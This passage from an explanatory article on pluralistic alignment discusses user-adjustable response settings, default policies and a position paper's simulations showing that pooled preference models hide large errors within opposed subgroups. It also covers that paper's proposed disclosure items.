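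A developer can also let the user choose, for example with a setting for more cautious or more direct answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this steerable pluralism. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues more broadly for training on individual preferences.

A developer can offer user settings without first detecting a group that wants them. A person with a rare view can ask for what they want when they need it. Settings also produce useful data because users label themselves by choosing one, though people who change settings may not resemble those who don't.

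Someone still has to decide which settings to offer, and a developer who doesn't know what divides people may leave out an important one. Users who never touch the settings get the default, so how it treats minorities still matters. Some choices also affect people other than the user. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

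For most small differences, the best choice seems to be a default based on average utility, with settings that users can change. Partial pooling is worth adding for people who have given enough answers. On topics where a hidden minority could suffer serious harm, no formula for combining the existing answers replaces asking more people.

### What to disclose

The ICML 2026 position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* simulates two groups with opposed preferences on five attributes. A model fitted to both groups' pooled choices learned weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the combined choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these errors are in probabilities, the typical prediction for a group member was off by about 25 percentage points. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error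 to overall error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences diverged.

The paper proposes that work on serving diverse users should disclose four things:

- which subgroups the data contain
- the estimated preferences within each subgroup, with their uncertainty
- how much the data leave undetermined
- how far the results depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

The simulation calculated the error within each group, but a developer with anonymous data cannot, because nobody knows which rater belongs to which group. For subtle differences, the ratio of the two errors would also stay close to 1 and give little warning. The detection limit would therefore be a useful fifth item. A developer can calculate it from the number of raters, answers and features before collecting any data.
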